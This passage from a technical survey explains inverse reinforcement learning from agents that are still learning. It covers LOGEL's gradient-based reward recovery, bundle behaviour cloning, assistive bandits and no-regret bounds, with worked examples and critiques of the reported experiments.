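For the control tasks, the learner trained with PPO. PPO isn't soft policy improvement, but it keeps the policy fixed while collecting data, which makes it easier to tell which actions came from which policy. The learner explored in 32 copies of the environment in parallel, and the observer saw one of them, which gave it 2,048 state–action pairs per policy. The observer then trained with PPO on the recovered reward for 2 million steps, starting from a policy that copied the learner's last observed behaviour.

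On the scale below, 0 is the score of the first policy the observer saw and 1 is the score of the last:

| Robot | Learner's updates shown | Observer's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

On three of the four robots, the observer performed much better than the behaviour it had watched. The Reacher result is the most convincing, while the Ant scores vary a lot.

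A score of 1 was not hard to reach, though, because the researchers stopped showing the learner's progress early in its training. They don't compare the observer with a learner that trained on the true reward for another 2 million steps. They also don't report what happens if the observer trains on the initial reward from step 3, which comes from imitation alone, so it's unclear how much the successive improvements contributed. They list scores of about 0.8 to 1.15 for two imitation methods, but those come from other papers and from near-optimal demonstrations, which left much less room for improvement. In a later comparison, the method performed worse than the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*.

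On Hopper, the observer ended up worse than the learner's first policy, by about as much as the learner had improved on that policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that falls are the cause. Early in training, the one-legged robot often falls within the first steps of an episode, which ends the episode. The data are therefore full of movements that lead to a fall, and the observer may have inferred that falling was rewarded. The paper leaves testing this explanation to later work.

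The fit in step 4 would make such a mistake harmful because it can't determine the constant term in the reward. Adding a constant c to R_φ and subtracting c/(1 − γ) from every fₖ leaves all the errors the same. This doesn't matter in Reacher and HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts equally long, but in Hopper a constant that is too low would favour falling at once. Ant's episodes can also end early, so this can't be the whole explanation. Setting fₖ to zero in states that end an episode would determine the constant. One of the two imitation methods, Discriminator Actor-Critic, corrects for the way episodes end, and it scored 0.99 on Hopper.

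## Modelling how the learner updates its policy (2020 onward)

The inversion theorem of Jacq and colleagues assumes that the learner makes a full soft improvement at every update. Many learning algorithms work differently. They change the policy's parameters a little at a time, in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli build this rule into the observer's model:

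θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ ∇J(θₜ)

Here θₜ denotes the policy's parameters at update t (the weights of a neural network, for example), ∇J is the gradient of the expected return, and αₜ is the step size. The method, LOGEL ("Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner"), assumes that every update follows this gradient, but the learner may still end up with a lower expected return than it started with.

A gradient step can lower the policy's return if it is too long. Suppose a delivery robot's policy has a single parameter θ, which sets how far to the right of the middle of its lane it drives. The only feature is minus the square of this distance, so μ(θ) = −θ². Its true weight is 1, so the return is also −θ². At θ = 1 the gradient is −2, and a step size of 1.2 moves the robot to 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. The robot has crossed the middle and ended up further out on the other side, and its return has fallen from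 −1 to −1.96.

An observer who assumes that later policies are better needs a weight w for which −1.96w is greater than −w. Only a negative weight satisfies this, so the observer concludes that the robot is rewarded for being far from the middle. An observer who uses the gradient rule solves −2.4 = 1.2 × (−2) × w and gets w = 1. If the robot continues in the same way, it moves to 1.96 and then to −2.74, and its return falls with every update. Ranking the policies by timestamp then gets every pair wrong, but the gradient rule still gives a weight of 1 each time.

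### Solving for the weights

With several features and parameters, the observer needs to know how each feature expectation responds to each parameter. Let Dₜ be the matrix of these rates of change at update t, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. Since J = w·μ, the gradient of the return is Dₜw. If Δₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ is the observed change in the parameters, the rule requires Δₜ = αₜDₜw. Real data won't satisfy this exactly, so LOGEL looks for the weights with the smallest squared error over all m updates:

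minimise Σₜ ‖Δₜ − αₜDₜw‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

(Σₜ αₜ² DₜᵀDₜ) w = Σₜ αₜ DₜᵀΔₜ

and therefore

**ŵ = (Σₜ αₜ² DₜᵀDₜ)⁻¹ Σₜ αₜ DₜᵀΔₜ**

Take the robot whose true weights are 1 for a delivery and −2 for a collision, and suppose its policy has two parameters, speed and braking distance. Each unit of speed adds 4 deliveries and 3 collisions, and each unit of braking distance removes 1 delivery and 2 collisions. The gradient of the return is then 4 − 6 = −2 for speed and −1 + 4 = 3 for braking distance. With a step size of 0.1, the robot lowers its speed by 0.2 and raises its braking distance by 0.3. The observer solves two equations:

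0.1 × (4w₁ + 3w₂) = −0.2

0.1 × (−w₁ − 2w₂) = 0.3

The only solution is (1, −2). One update is enough to get the ratio right, which two correct comparisons did not do. After the update, the robot makes about 1.1 fewer deliveries and has about 1.2 fewer collisions. An observer who knew only that the new policy was better might equally well conclude that deliveries are bad and collisions don't matter.

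The formula needs an invertible matrix. If the robot never meets a door under any setting of its parameters, the column for doors contains only zeros and the data can't determine that weight. In such cases, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty of λ‖w‖² to the squared error, which adds λ to each entry on the diagonal of the matrix. The weight of a door would then be zero, which could mislead a robot that has to use doors, just as the Walker's weights misled the Puller.

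### When the observer sees only episodes

An observer who watches the robot drive doesn't see its parameters, its gradients or its step sizes. In principle, they could search for the rewards and step sizes that make all the observed actions most probable. But each policy depends on the gradients at all the earlier ones, so this would require derivatives of the return of up to the m-th order. LOGEL splits the problem into steps:

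1. For each policy, find the parameters that make its observed actions most probable. This is behavioural cloning, a form of imitation.
2. Estimate each Dₜ from the same episodes, using a standard estimator of the policy gradient with each feature in turn in place of the reward.
3. Guess the step sizes and compute the weights with the formula above.
4. Hold the weights fixed and compute the best step size for each update:

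   αₜ = max(ε, (Dₜw)·Δₜ / ‖Dₜw‖²)

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle.

The small constant ε keeps every step size positive. Without it, LOGEL could fit the same data by reversing the sign of every weight and using negative step sizes, which would mean the learner was lowering its reward. The formula in step 4 fails if Dₜw is zero, which happens when the learner reaches a point where the gradient vanishes.

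If the step sizes are unknown, the scale of the reward can't be determined, as was the case for Jacq and colleagues when α was unknown. Here the ratio between the reward weights may also be impossible to determine. Suppose the parameters affect only deliveries at the time of one update and only collisions at the time of the next. Doubling the second step size and halving the weight of a collision then fits the data equally well. Separating step sizes from weights requires updates in which the parameters affect several features at once.

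### An error that more updates don't remove

Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound for the case where the observer knows the parameters and step sizes but has to estimate the gradients. With d parameters, k features, m updates and n episodes per policy, and with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C · (M/λ) · √(dk · ln(2/δ) / 2n) · (√(ln(dk)/m) + √(dk))

where C is a constant, M limits the size of the gradients and δ is one part of the probability that the bound fails. In this formula, λ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix, so it is small when some combination of features hardly responds to the parameters.

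The number of updates m appears only in the first term of the last bracket. With 10 parameters and 5 features, increasing m from 1 to 100 lowers the bracket by 20%, from about 9.1 to 7.3. Collecting 100 times as many episodes from each policy lowers the whole bound by 90%.

The remaining error arises because the estimated gradients appear on both sides of the least-squares equation. Suppose a single feature has a true gradient of −2 at every update, and the observer estimates it as −1 half of the time and −3 the other half. With a step size of 1 and a true weight of 1, the parameter changes by −2 each time. The estimated weight is (1 × 2 + 3 × 2) / (1² + 3²) = 0.8, and seeing more updates doesn't correct it. The errors cancel in the numerator, but they accumulate in the denominator because they are squared. Weights tend to be underestimated more for features with noisier gradients, so a rare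 event such as a collision might look less important than it is.

A second bound includes the error from cloning the policies. It covers one update of a learner whose actions are normally distributed around a linear function of the state. In this case, the error in the weights falls as 1/√n.

Ramponi and colleagues tested the theory in a grid world with five areas, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0 points per step. Entering the last area sends the agent back to the start. The learner followed an estimate of the gradient, and the observer knew the learner's parameters. The recovered weights came close to the true ones after a single update if the observer had enough episodes, or after several updates with only five episodes of 20 steps each. Ramponi and colleagues conclude that the error that doesn't shrink with more updates had no effect on the recovered weights in this test. A reviewer of *Inverse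 Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* asked why the difference between the recovered and true weights then didn't fall to zero.

The task may be part of the answer. Every cell belongs to exactly one area and every episode has the same length, so the data can't determine a constant added to all five weights.

### Learners that follow another rule

A second test in the same grid used four learners, and the observer had to clone their policies. Only one learner followed the gradient of its return. The other three used Q-learning, soft value iteration and the soft policy improvement that Jacq and colleagues assume. LOGEL's rewards led to good behaviour with all four. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed with the gradient learner, and for the learners using Q-learning and soft value iteration it needed more updates than LOGEL.

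LOGEL may work on these learners because they also shift probability towards actions that lead to more reward, so their updates roughly follow the gradient of expected reward. Its fitted step sizes also allow for a learner whose policy changes slowly, whereas assuming full soft improvements does not.

But a rule that is only roughly right can distort the trade-offs between rewards. Suppose the town has two forks, and going left is worth 1 point more than going right at both. The robot goes left half of the time at the first fork and 90% of the time at the second. A learner that pays a penalty for departing from its old policy raises the log-odds of going left, ln[p/(1 − p)], by the same amount at both forks, say 0.1. For a learner that follows the plain gradient, the change would be in proportion to p(1 − p), because an action that is already a habit has little room to become more frequent.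 An observer who assumes the plain gradient with a step size of 1 therefore infers

| | First fork | Second fork |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going left, p | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Observed change in log-odds | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inferred advantage of left | 0.40 | 1.11 |

The observer correctly infers that left is better at both forks, but wrongly infers that the second fork is almost three times as important as the first. This mistake would matter to a robot that has to give up one fork to reach the other, but it would stay hidden in a robot that only chooses a direction at each fork, because that robot would still go left both times.

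A preliminary driving experiment in the appendix shows errors of this kind. A simulated car had to enter a busier road at a junction. Its policy was a set of rules with adjustable numbers, and its learning algorithm varied those numbers directly instead of varying single actions. Because the rules weren't differentiable, Ramponi and colleagues fitted a linear policy in their place. The table shows the true and recovered weights after ten updates, scaled to be comparable:

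| | Time | Jerk | Harsh slowing | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Recovered weights | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets of weights quite similar. The order of importance is right, but the ratios between the weights are far off. A crash is as bad as about 590 decision steps of delay under the true weights, but only 24 under the recovered weights. A car trained on the recovered reward might therefore accept a much higher risk of crashing to save time. We can't tell from the experiment how much of this error comes from the wrong update rule, the substitute policy or noise in the gradients.

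### Reacher and Hopper

The tests on simulated robots also used a learner that breaks the assumption, because it trained with PPO, which doesn't follow the plain gradient. The robots were Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, and Hopper, the one-legged robot on which Jacq and colleagues had failed. The observers saw updates 10 to 20, because the earlier ones were too noisy, and then trained new policies with PPO on the rewards they had recovered. The tests also included T-REX, with the order of the updates as its ranking.

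| Observer | Form of the reward | Reacher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGEL | Linear, with chosen features | Good, but slow to learn from | Good |
| Jacq and colleagues | Neural network | Better than LOGEL | Failed |
| T-REX, time order | Neural network | Failed | Good, but below LOGEL |

The Hopper results support LOGEL less strongly than they seem to, because the observers didn't have the same information. LOGEL's reward for Hopper had two features, the distance moved since the last step and the squared size of the motor commands. Both are terms in the simulator's own reward, so LOGEL only had to learn their relative weights. Jacq and colleagues' method had to learn a whole neural network, which they suspected had come to reward falling. LOGEL could hardly have made that mistake, because its features don't describe the robot's posture. One reviewer argued that the difference in information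 could easily explain the result. Another suggested giving all the methods the same linear features, which would have separated the effect of the update rule from that of the features.

On Reacher, LOGEL used 26 features for different distances between the arm and its target, plus the size of the motor commands. It started with a much smaller advantage on this task, and the competing method did better.

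The reviewers were also puzzled that training on LOGEL's reward gave better results on Hopper for a while than training on the true reward. They thought the paper didn't explain whether this was noise or a real difference between the rewards. One of them added that a high score on the robots doesn't prove that LOGEL found the right weights, since other weights might lead to the same behaviour.

The method's linear reward requires someone to choose suitable features, which neither T-REX nor the method of Jacq and colleagues needs. Cloning requires enough episodes from every policy and assumes that only one set of parameters fits the learner's behaviour, which is rarely true of neural networks. Networks with different weights can behave in the same way, so the difference between two cloned networks may come more from the cloning than from changes in the learner.

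One reviewer asked how often a gradient learner with a sensible step size gets substantially worse early in training, since tolerating setbacks is LOGEL's main advantage. This remains unanswered because none of the experiments compares learners with and without setbacks. The experiments also don't include people, although Ramponi and colleagues cite evidence that human learning resembles a gradient method.

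### When every episode comes from a different policy

An observer has plenty of episodes from which to clone each policy of a PPO learner, but only one episode per policy if the learner updates after every episode. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) group B consecutive episodes and clone a single policy from all of them, a method they call bundle behaviour cloning.

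The size of the bundle involves a compromise. Suppose the robot passes a fork once per episode, and its chance of turning left starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point each time. The observer wants to estimate the first policy:

| Episodes in the bundle | Average chance of left | Error from later policies | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 points | 46 points |
| 15 | 37% | 7 points | 12 points |
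| 45 | 52% | 22 points | 7 points |

One episode says almost nothing about the policy, while 45 episodes mix policies that differ too much. Of these three sizes, 15 works best.

Sivakumar and colleagues assume that the observer knows the learner's step size, that this step size is small, and that the observer can see every state and action. They also assume that no update changes the learner's action probabilities in any state by more than ε, measured by total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event). If each episode has T steps and the learner's policy is one of |Π| candidates, then with high probability the average squared error of the cloned policy is at most

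4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

The middle term is the error from chance, which shrinks as the bundle grows, while the other two terms come from the changing policy and grow with the bundle. For a single episode, the corresponding bound is 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / T. Bundling therefore gives a better guarantee when ε is small enough, but can do worse than ordinary cloning when the learner changes quickly.

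The guarantee is weak at the settings used in the experiment. With γ = 0.999 and bundles of 15 episodes, the first term is about 56,000ε. The squared error is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if each update changes the probabilities by less than about 0.00002. The bound is probably too pessimistic, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) allows small changes in the policy to add up over a thousand steps, while the episodes last only 15 steps. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, although each one is an update of the one before.

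Sivakumar and colleagues find the reward by replacing LOGEL's linear features with a neural network that scores the next state. They train it so that the score, multiplied by the gradient of the cloned policy, matches the change in parameters from one bundle to the next. This removes the need to choose features, but it relies on the details of the learner's update. Their formula gives each action credit only for the reward of the next state, whereas REINFORCE, the usual version of the algorithm, gives it credit for all the later rewards in the episode. If the learner used REINFORCE, the network would learn something closer to the value of a state than to its reward.

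They tested the method in a 7 × 7 grid. The goal in the far corner is worth 20 points and every other cell costs between 2 and 5. The learner trained for 5,000 episodes, which gave 333 bundles. Because different weights in a network can produce the same behaviour, the observer used only the last layer of each cloned network. The table shows the average reward earned by policies trained on the recovered rewards:

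| Network used for cloning | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Same as the learner's (2 layers, 16 units) | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| 2 layers, 8 units | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| 2 layers, 24 units | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| 2 layers, 32 units | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| 3 layers, 16 units | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
| 5 layers, 16 units | 54.9 ± 1.3 |
| *Learner trained on the true reward* | *57.5 ± 4.2* |

The observer therefore doesn't need to know the learner's exact network, which had been one of the reviewers' concerns about LOGEL. But the wrong network can reduce performance, and it's hard to predict which one will, since five layers did better than three. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried bundles twice as long and skipped every other step, to make the policies in a bundle less dependent on each other. This lowered the average reward to 54.6.

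The method recovered the rough shape of the reward from only the first 750 episodes. Its estimates were least certain for cells that the learner rarely entered, such as the bottom left corner. The experiments include neither LOGEL nor ordinary cloning, so the argument for bundling episodes rather than cloning single ones is theoretical.

### Watching the gradients themselves

Another line of research assumes that the observer can see the learner's noisy gradients. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) describes an observer who uses them to run a random walk through parameter space. The gradients push the walk toward higher expected reward and added noise keeps it moving, so in the long run the time it spends near parameters θ is proportional to exp(βR(θ)), where R(θ) is the expected reward at θ. The logarithm of these times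 gives an estimate of R up to a constant. With β = 1, for example, if the walk spends 7.4 times as long near one setting of the parameters as near another, the expected reward at the first is about 2 points higher.

This method needs no features, and like LOGEL it doesn't need the learner to improve. The gradients come from wherever the learner is, so the observer doesn't choose where to measure them. The estimate can also follow a reward that changes over time. However, it only shows how good each setting of the learner's parameters is, not which states or actions make it good, so it would be of little use for training a different robot.

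The 2020 analysis describes long-run behaviour. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) adds guarantees for a limited number of observations made while the learner is still running its algorithm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the approach to an adversary's radar that adapts how it senses its surroundings. The aim is to estimate the radar's objective from noisy and partly wrong gradients.

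Most observers are unlikely to have access to the learner's gradients or to know its update rule. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) requires neither, but its observer has to intervene. A principal watches several agents play an unknown game repeatedly, and can pay them for particular actions and send them signals. The agents only have to be no-regret learners, meaning that their average loss compared with the best fixed choice tends to zero, and they don't have to have reached an equilibrium. Payments let the principal measure preferences on a known scale. For example, if an agent settles on the right-hand road only when the payment for it exceeds 3 points, the left-hand road must be worth about 3 points more to that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also don't assume that the observer knows the update rule, but their observer cannot intervene.

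## What a learner's behaviour can reveal about its reward (2019 to 2026)

LOGEL and the inversion theorem of Jacq and colleagues both assume that the learner uses a particular update rule, and an observer usually can't check whether it does. Other researchers have asked how much a learner's behaviour reveals under weaker assumptions. Several start with the multi-armed bandit, a single-state task in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and gets a random reward each time. Each arm has its own average reward, which the player can discover only by trying that arm. The player's regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time.

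### Helping someone who doesn't yet know what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds a robot that acts on the player's behalf. In each round, the player asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another one. The player then sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot sees the player's requests but never the rewards.

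If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally asks for the wrong arm, the robot can pull the arm they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. Someone who has to learn about the arms from scratch can't achieve this, because their regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

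The same strategy can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose a woman knows she quite likes comedies. She would like most thrillers even more, but the first one she saw was bad. If she always asks for the genre that has been best so far, she will keep asking for comedies. The robot agrees with her, and neither of them ever tries another thriller. Random slips average out over time, but this kind of mistake sustains itself. The robot can prevent it if it keeps trying every arm, though less and less often, and otherwise pulls the most requested arm. This works if the person asks most often for the arm with the best average so far.

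A person who learns poorly alone can be easier for a robot to help than one who learns well. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and a person requests the same arm again after a 1 and switches at random after a 0. Alone, this person would keep choosing worse arms for a fixed share of the time. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each request, so it can run the best known bandit algorithm as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this pair had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. Across 12 strategies, those that revealed more about the best arm in the first five rounds tended to have lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82).

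Chan and colleagues also tested robots that had the wrong model of the person. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward:

| Simulated person's strategy | Correct model | Robot assumes a noisy expert | Robot assumes the strategy in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Keep after a 1, switch after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
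| Choose each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favour good and uncertain arms, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |

Treating a learner as a noisy expert left the person worse off than no help in three of the four cases. Help based on one model of learning benefited everyone, including people whose learning it described wrongly. But wrong models don't help in general, since the person in the first row did worse with help than without it under every model except the correct one.

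### When the learner stops trying an option

An observer who can't intervene can learn only from the order of the choices. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, return to Stuart Russell's 1998 question of whether we can determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". In a bandit problem, a player who always pulls the best arm shows only that the others are no better. A learner takes longer to stop pulling an arm that is nearly as good as the best, so when it stops pulling each arm also indicates how much worse that arm is.

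One common algorithm pulls all the remaining arms in turn. After n pulls of each, it uses a margin of error of C = √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds, and drops any arm whose average is at least 2C below the best. An observer who knows this rule can work out the gap from the moment the learner drops the arm:

gap ≈ 2√(2 ln T / n)

In a game of 10,000 rounds, an arm that the learner drops after 200 pulls is about 0.61 worse than the best one, and an arm that it drops after 800 pulls is about 0.30 worse. The observer can work this out without seeing any rewards. Guo and colleagues give a similar formula for learners that keep returning to weak arms. If the observer doesn't know the size of the margins, the estimated gaps are still correct up to a common factor, so they still show when one arm's gap is twice another's.

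How accurately an observer can estimate an arm's reward depends on how often the learner pulls that arm. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) for an arm pulled n times on average. Efficient learners pull bad arms only about ln T times in T rounds, so extending the game from a thousand rounds to a million doubles n for those arms and lowers this limit by about 30%. With two arms, the learner's regret must quadruple for the observer's error to halve.

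Some learners' behaviour doesn't reveal how much the arms' average rewards differ. For example, a learner might pull arms at random for a period fixed in advance, then commit to the one with the best average. With a suitable period, its average loss tends to zero, so it is a no-regret learner. But its behaviour shows only which arm had the best average, because the length of the trial period doesn't depend on the rewards.

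Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the arms, which may be wrong, instead of the true averages. They study learners that choose arm a with probability

q(a) = v((m(a) − c) / s(a))

where m(a) is the learner's estimate of the arm's average, s(a) is its uncertainty, v is an increasing function, and c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Inverting v gives m(a) = s(a) · v⁻¹(q(a)) + c, and c cancels when the observer compares two arms. If the observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards, the choices so far determine s(a).

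The observer still has to estimate the probabilities, and small errors matter more as the learner explores less. If v is the cumulative normal curve and s(a) = 1, overestimating a probability of 30% by one percentage point changes the inferred belief by 0.03, while the same error on a probability of 0.1% changes it by 0.8. Petriconi and colleagues therefore measure accuracy only in rounds where the learner is still exploring.

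### Evidence from a change in behaviour

In larger tasks, a learner may also have to find out what its actions do. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, handle this by simulating a learner for each candidate reward:

1. Compute how likely each simulated learner is to produce the next observed episode, and update the probability of its candidate reward by Bayes' rule.
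2. Work out the rewards that the episode would have earned under each candidate.
3. Let each simulated learner update its policy using those rewards, then repeat with the next episode.

Suppose one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps the fruits. An observer tries to infer which fruit a person prefers from the button they press. At ε = 0.5 the choice of button makes no difference, so someone who understands the machine picks at random, and their choice doesn't reveal which fruit they prefer.

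A learner hasn't found this out yet, so it draws a wrong conclusion from a chance result, and that reveals its preference. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, the learner values a button at half its first result, and β = 2. If the first press gives a banana, a banana lover then values that button at 0.5 and presses it again with probability 73%, while an apple lover values it at −0.5 and presses it again with probability 27%. An observer who started at 50% and sees a second press of the same button should now think the learner is a banana lover with probability 73%.

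When the buttons are reliable, the person who understands them is more informative than the learner. At ε = 0.1, one press by that person raises the probability of one preference to 96%, while the probability is only 73% after the learner's second press.

Giles and Chan also built a task with four rewards that differed only by shaping. A fixed policy gave the observer no information about which reward was true, but by watching the learner with β = 5, the observer eventually became almost certain of the true reward. This is probably because the learner started with all its estimates at zero. Shaping shifts its estimates for actions it has tried but not for those it hasn't, which affects what it tries next.

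The main test was a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two goals. Each goal was worth between 0 and 4 points, which gives 25 candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. An observer that wrongly assumed the learner's policy was fixed gave the true reward a probability barely above 4% after 181 episodes, and the learner's earliest episodes misled it most.

Assuming the right kind of learner but the wrong settings did much less harm than assuming a fixed policy. The learners in this test had a parameter λ that set how they judged an action. At λ = 1 they used the rewards that followed, and at λ = 0 they used the next reward plus their own estimate of the rewards after that. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%, five times the prior, for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches did about as badly as assuming a fixed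 policy.

Whether a learner reveals more than a fixed policy depends on the task and on β. In the grid, the learner was more informative at β = 2 and less at β = 10. In small random tasks, the learner's episodes were less informative individually but more informative together. Giles and Chan explain that a fixed policy repeatedly gives evidence about which behaviour is best, whereas a learner reacts to many different experiences. Their experiments used only simulated learners, and the observer always knew β.

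### People learning a puzzle

People solving the Tower of Hanoi are an example of learners whose true objective is known. In *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava asked people to move four disks between three pegs to match a target arrangement, using at most one and a half times the minimum number of moves. People solved 58% of the puzzles without feedback and 91.5% when a program marked each move as good or bad.

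Gupta and colleagues then applied a standard form of IRL, which treats people as noisy experts. They used only the last five of each person's ten attempts, because people might still have been learning during the first five. The 81 possible arrangements fall into three regions, and the target was always in one of the two regions away from the start. For people who had received no feedback, the inferred reward was spread over both of these, including the one without the target.

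Gupta and colleagues attribute the misplaced reward mainly to failed attempts. When they used only successful attempts, much of it disappeared. Leaving out the early attempts hadn't been enough, since people without feedback showed no consistent improvement over the ten attempts. A learner's behaviour can stabilise before the learner masters the task. The researchers could identify the successful attempts because they had set the target, but an observer who doesn't know the objective can't tell which attempts succeeded.

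They also compared several models of how people used the feedback. The best model generally treated feedback as evidence of a move's long-run value, as TAMER does with feedback from human trainers. This interpretation was correct, because the program based its feedback on whether a move brought the person closer to the target.

### Two replacements for steady improvement

Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for guarantees that don't depend on a known update rule. A learner acts for T steps, and the observer estimates its reward at every step. In the simplest version there is only one state and the rewards aren't random. They replace the monotonic-improvement assumption with either of two weaker ones:

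- **No regret.** The learner's regret after T steps is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T.
- **Convergence to a Boltzmann policy.** The learner chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βR̂ₜ(a)), and its estimate R̂ₜ approaches the true reward R\*. The largest error in R̂ₜ at each step, added up over T steps, is at most f(T).

Both allow the learner to get worse at times. If regret is bounded by f(T) = √T and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a no-regret learner can choose the worst action 100 times in 10,000 steps, and all 100 can come at the end. An observer who assumed that later actions are better would then conclude that the worst action has the highest reward.

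With a no-regret learner, the observer can do almost as well as the learner by copying it. At each step, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's previous action and 0 to everything else. Anyone who acts on this estimate repeats the learner's previous action. If b is an arbitrary first action and a\* is the best one, the total loss is

[R\*(a\*) − R\*(b)] + Σₜ₌₂ᵀ [R\*(a\*) − R\*(aₜ₋₁)] ≤ 1 + f(T)

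The first action adds at most 1 point to the total loss, and each later term is the learner's loss from the previous step, so the average loss tends to zero. But the observer does no better than the learner, and the estimated reward contains only the learner's last choice.

An observer who must pick one action at the end can choose the learner's most frequent one. With |A| actions, the learner takes this action in at least T/|A| steps, so its loss per step is at most |A| · f(T)/T. With four actions and f(T) = √T, this bound is 0.04 after 10,000 steps. The robot that played only comedies used the same rule, but it failed because its user wasn't a no-regret learner.

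### What a no-regret learner can hide

Copying the learner identifies a good action, but not how much worse the others are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more than this. Suppose a learner always takes the first of two actions. It has no regret if the rewards are (1, 0) or (½, ½). The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases. The two reward vectors are about 0.71 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Over 1,000 steps the total error can therefore be at least 350, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps, T.

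This learner never has to explore, but the same problem can arise for one that does. Suppose a learner tries each of three actions once, in a fixed order, and then keeps to the best. It has little regret under any reward, yet it behaves identically whether the rewards are (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0, 0). Guo and colleagues can measure the gaps between the actions' rewards only because their learners explore for longer when the gap is small, and because the observer knows the rule they follow. An observer who can offer payments, as in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, can also overcome this problem.

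### Learners that keep making mistakes

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never stops taking worse actions, and these continuing mistakes let the observer measure the whole reward. If pₜ(a) is the share of steps so far on which the learner took action a, the observer's estimate is

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) · [ln pₜ(a) − average of ln pₜ over all actions] + constant

At the fork, where going left was worth 2.2 points more than going right, this calculation gave only 0.41 after the first hundred episodes. If the robot then goes right 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 2.16 after 10,000 episodes, because the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the data.

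Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once the learner has tried every action, the largest error in Rₜ is with probability 1 − δ at most

(2 / βκ) · √(2 ln(2|A|(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + (1/κ) · f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

The first term comes from estimating the learner's policy from a limited number of actions, and the second from the learner's own errors about the reward. κ is the smallest probability that any action has in the data or under the final Boltzmann policy.

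As in the method of Jacq and colleagues, the logarithm weakens the bound by magnifying errors for rare actions. An error of 0.1 percentage points in an action's frequency matters ten times as much when the frequency is 1% as when it is 10%. At the fork, with β = 1, δ = 0.05 and f(t) = √t, the bound after 10,000 episodes is about 1.1 points. The true rewards, centred on zero, are only +1.1 and −1.1, so the bound allows errors about as large as the rewards themselves. If the robot went right only 1% of the time, the bound would be about ten times as large. The typical error is much smaller, at around 0.02 points for a robot whose probability of going right stays at 10%.

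A learner's reward is harder to infer from its behaviour when the learner chooses more consistently. For example, doubling β at the fork lowers the chance of going right from 10% to about 1%, which makes the first term of the bound roughly four times as large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two conjectures open. One is that some method can predict the Boltzmann policy with a total Kullback–Leibler divergence of order β√(|A|T). The other extends this to many states, with an extra factor polynomial in the number of states and actions. An accurate reward implies an accurate policy, so the existing bound already covers learners that try every action often. The conjectured bounds don't contain κ, so they would also cover learners that rarely take some actions.

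### Several states

For tasks with many states, they say that copying the learner's last action in each state limits the loss to |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. Their only argument is that "the same simple proof" applies. But that proof relies on the observer repeating the learner's actions one step late. With several states, a different first action can take the observer to a state the learner never visits.

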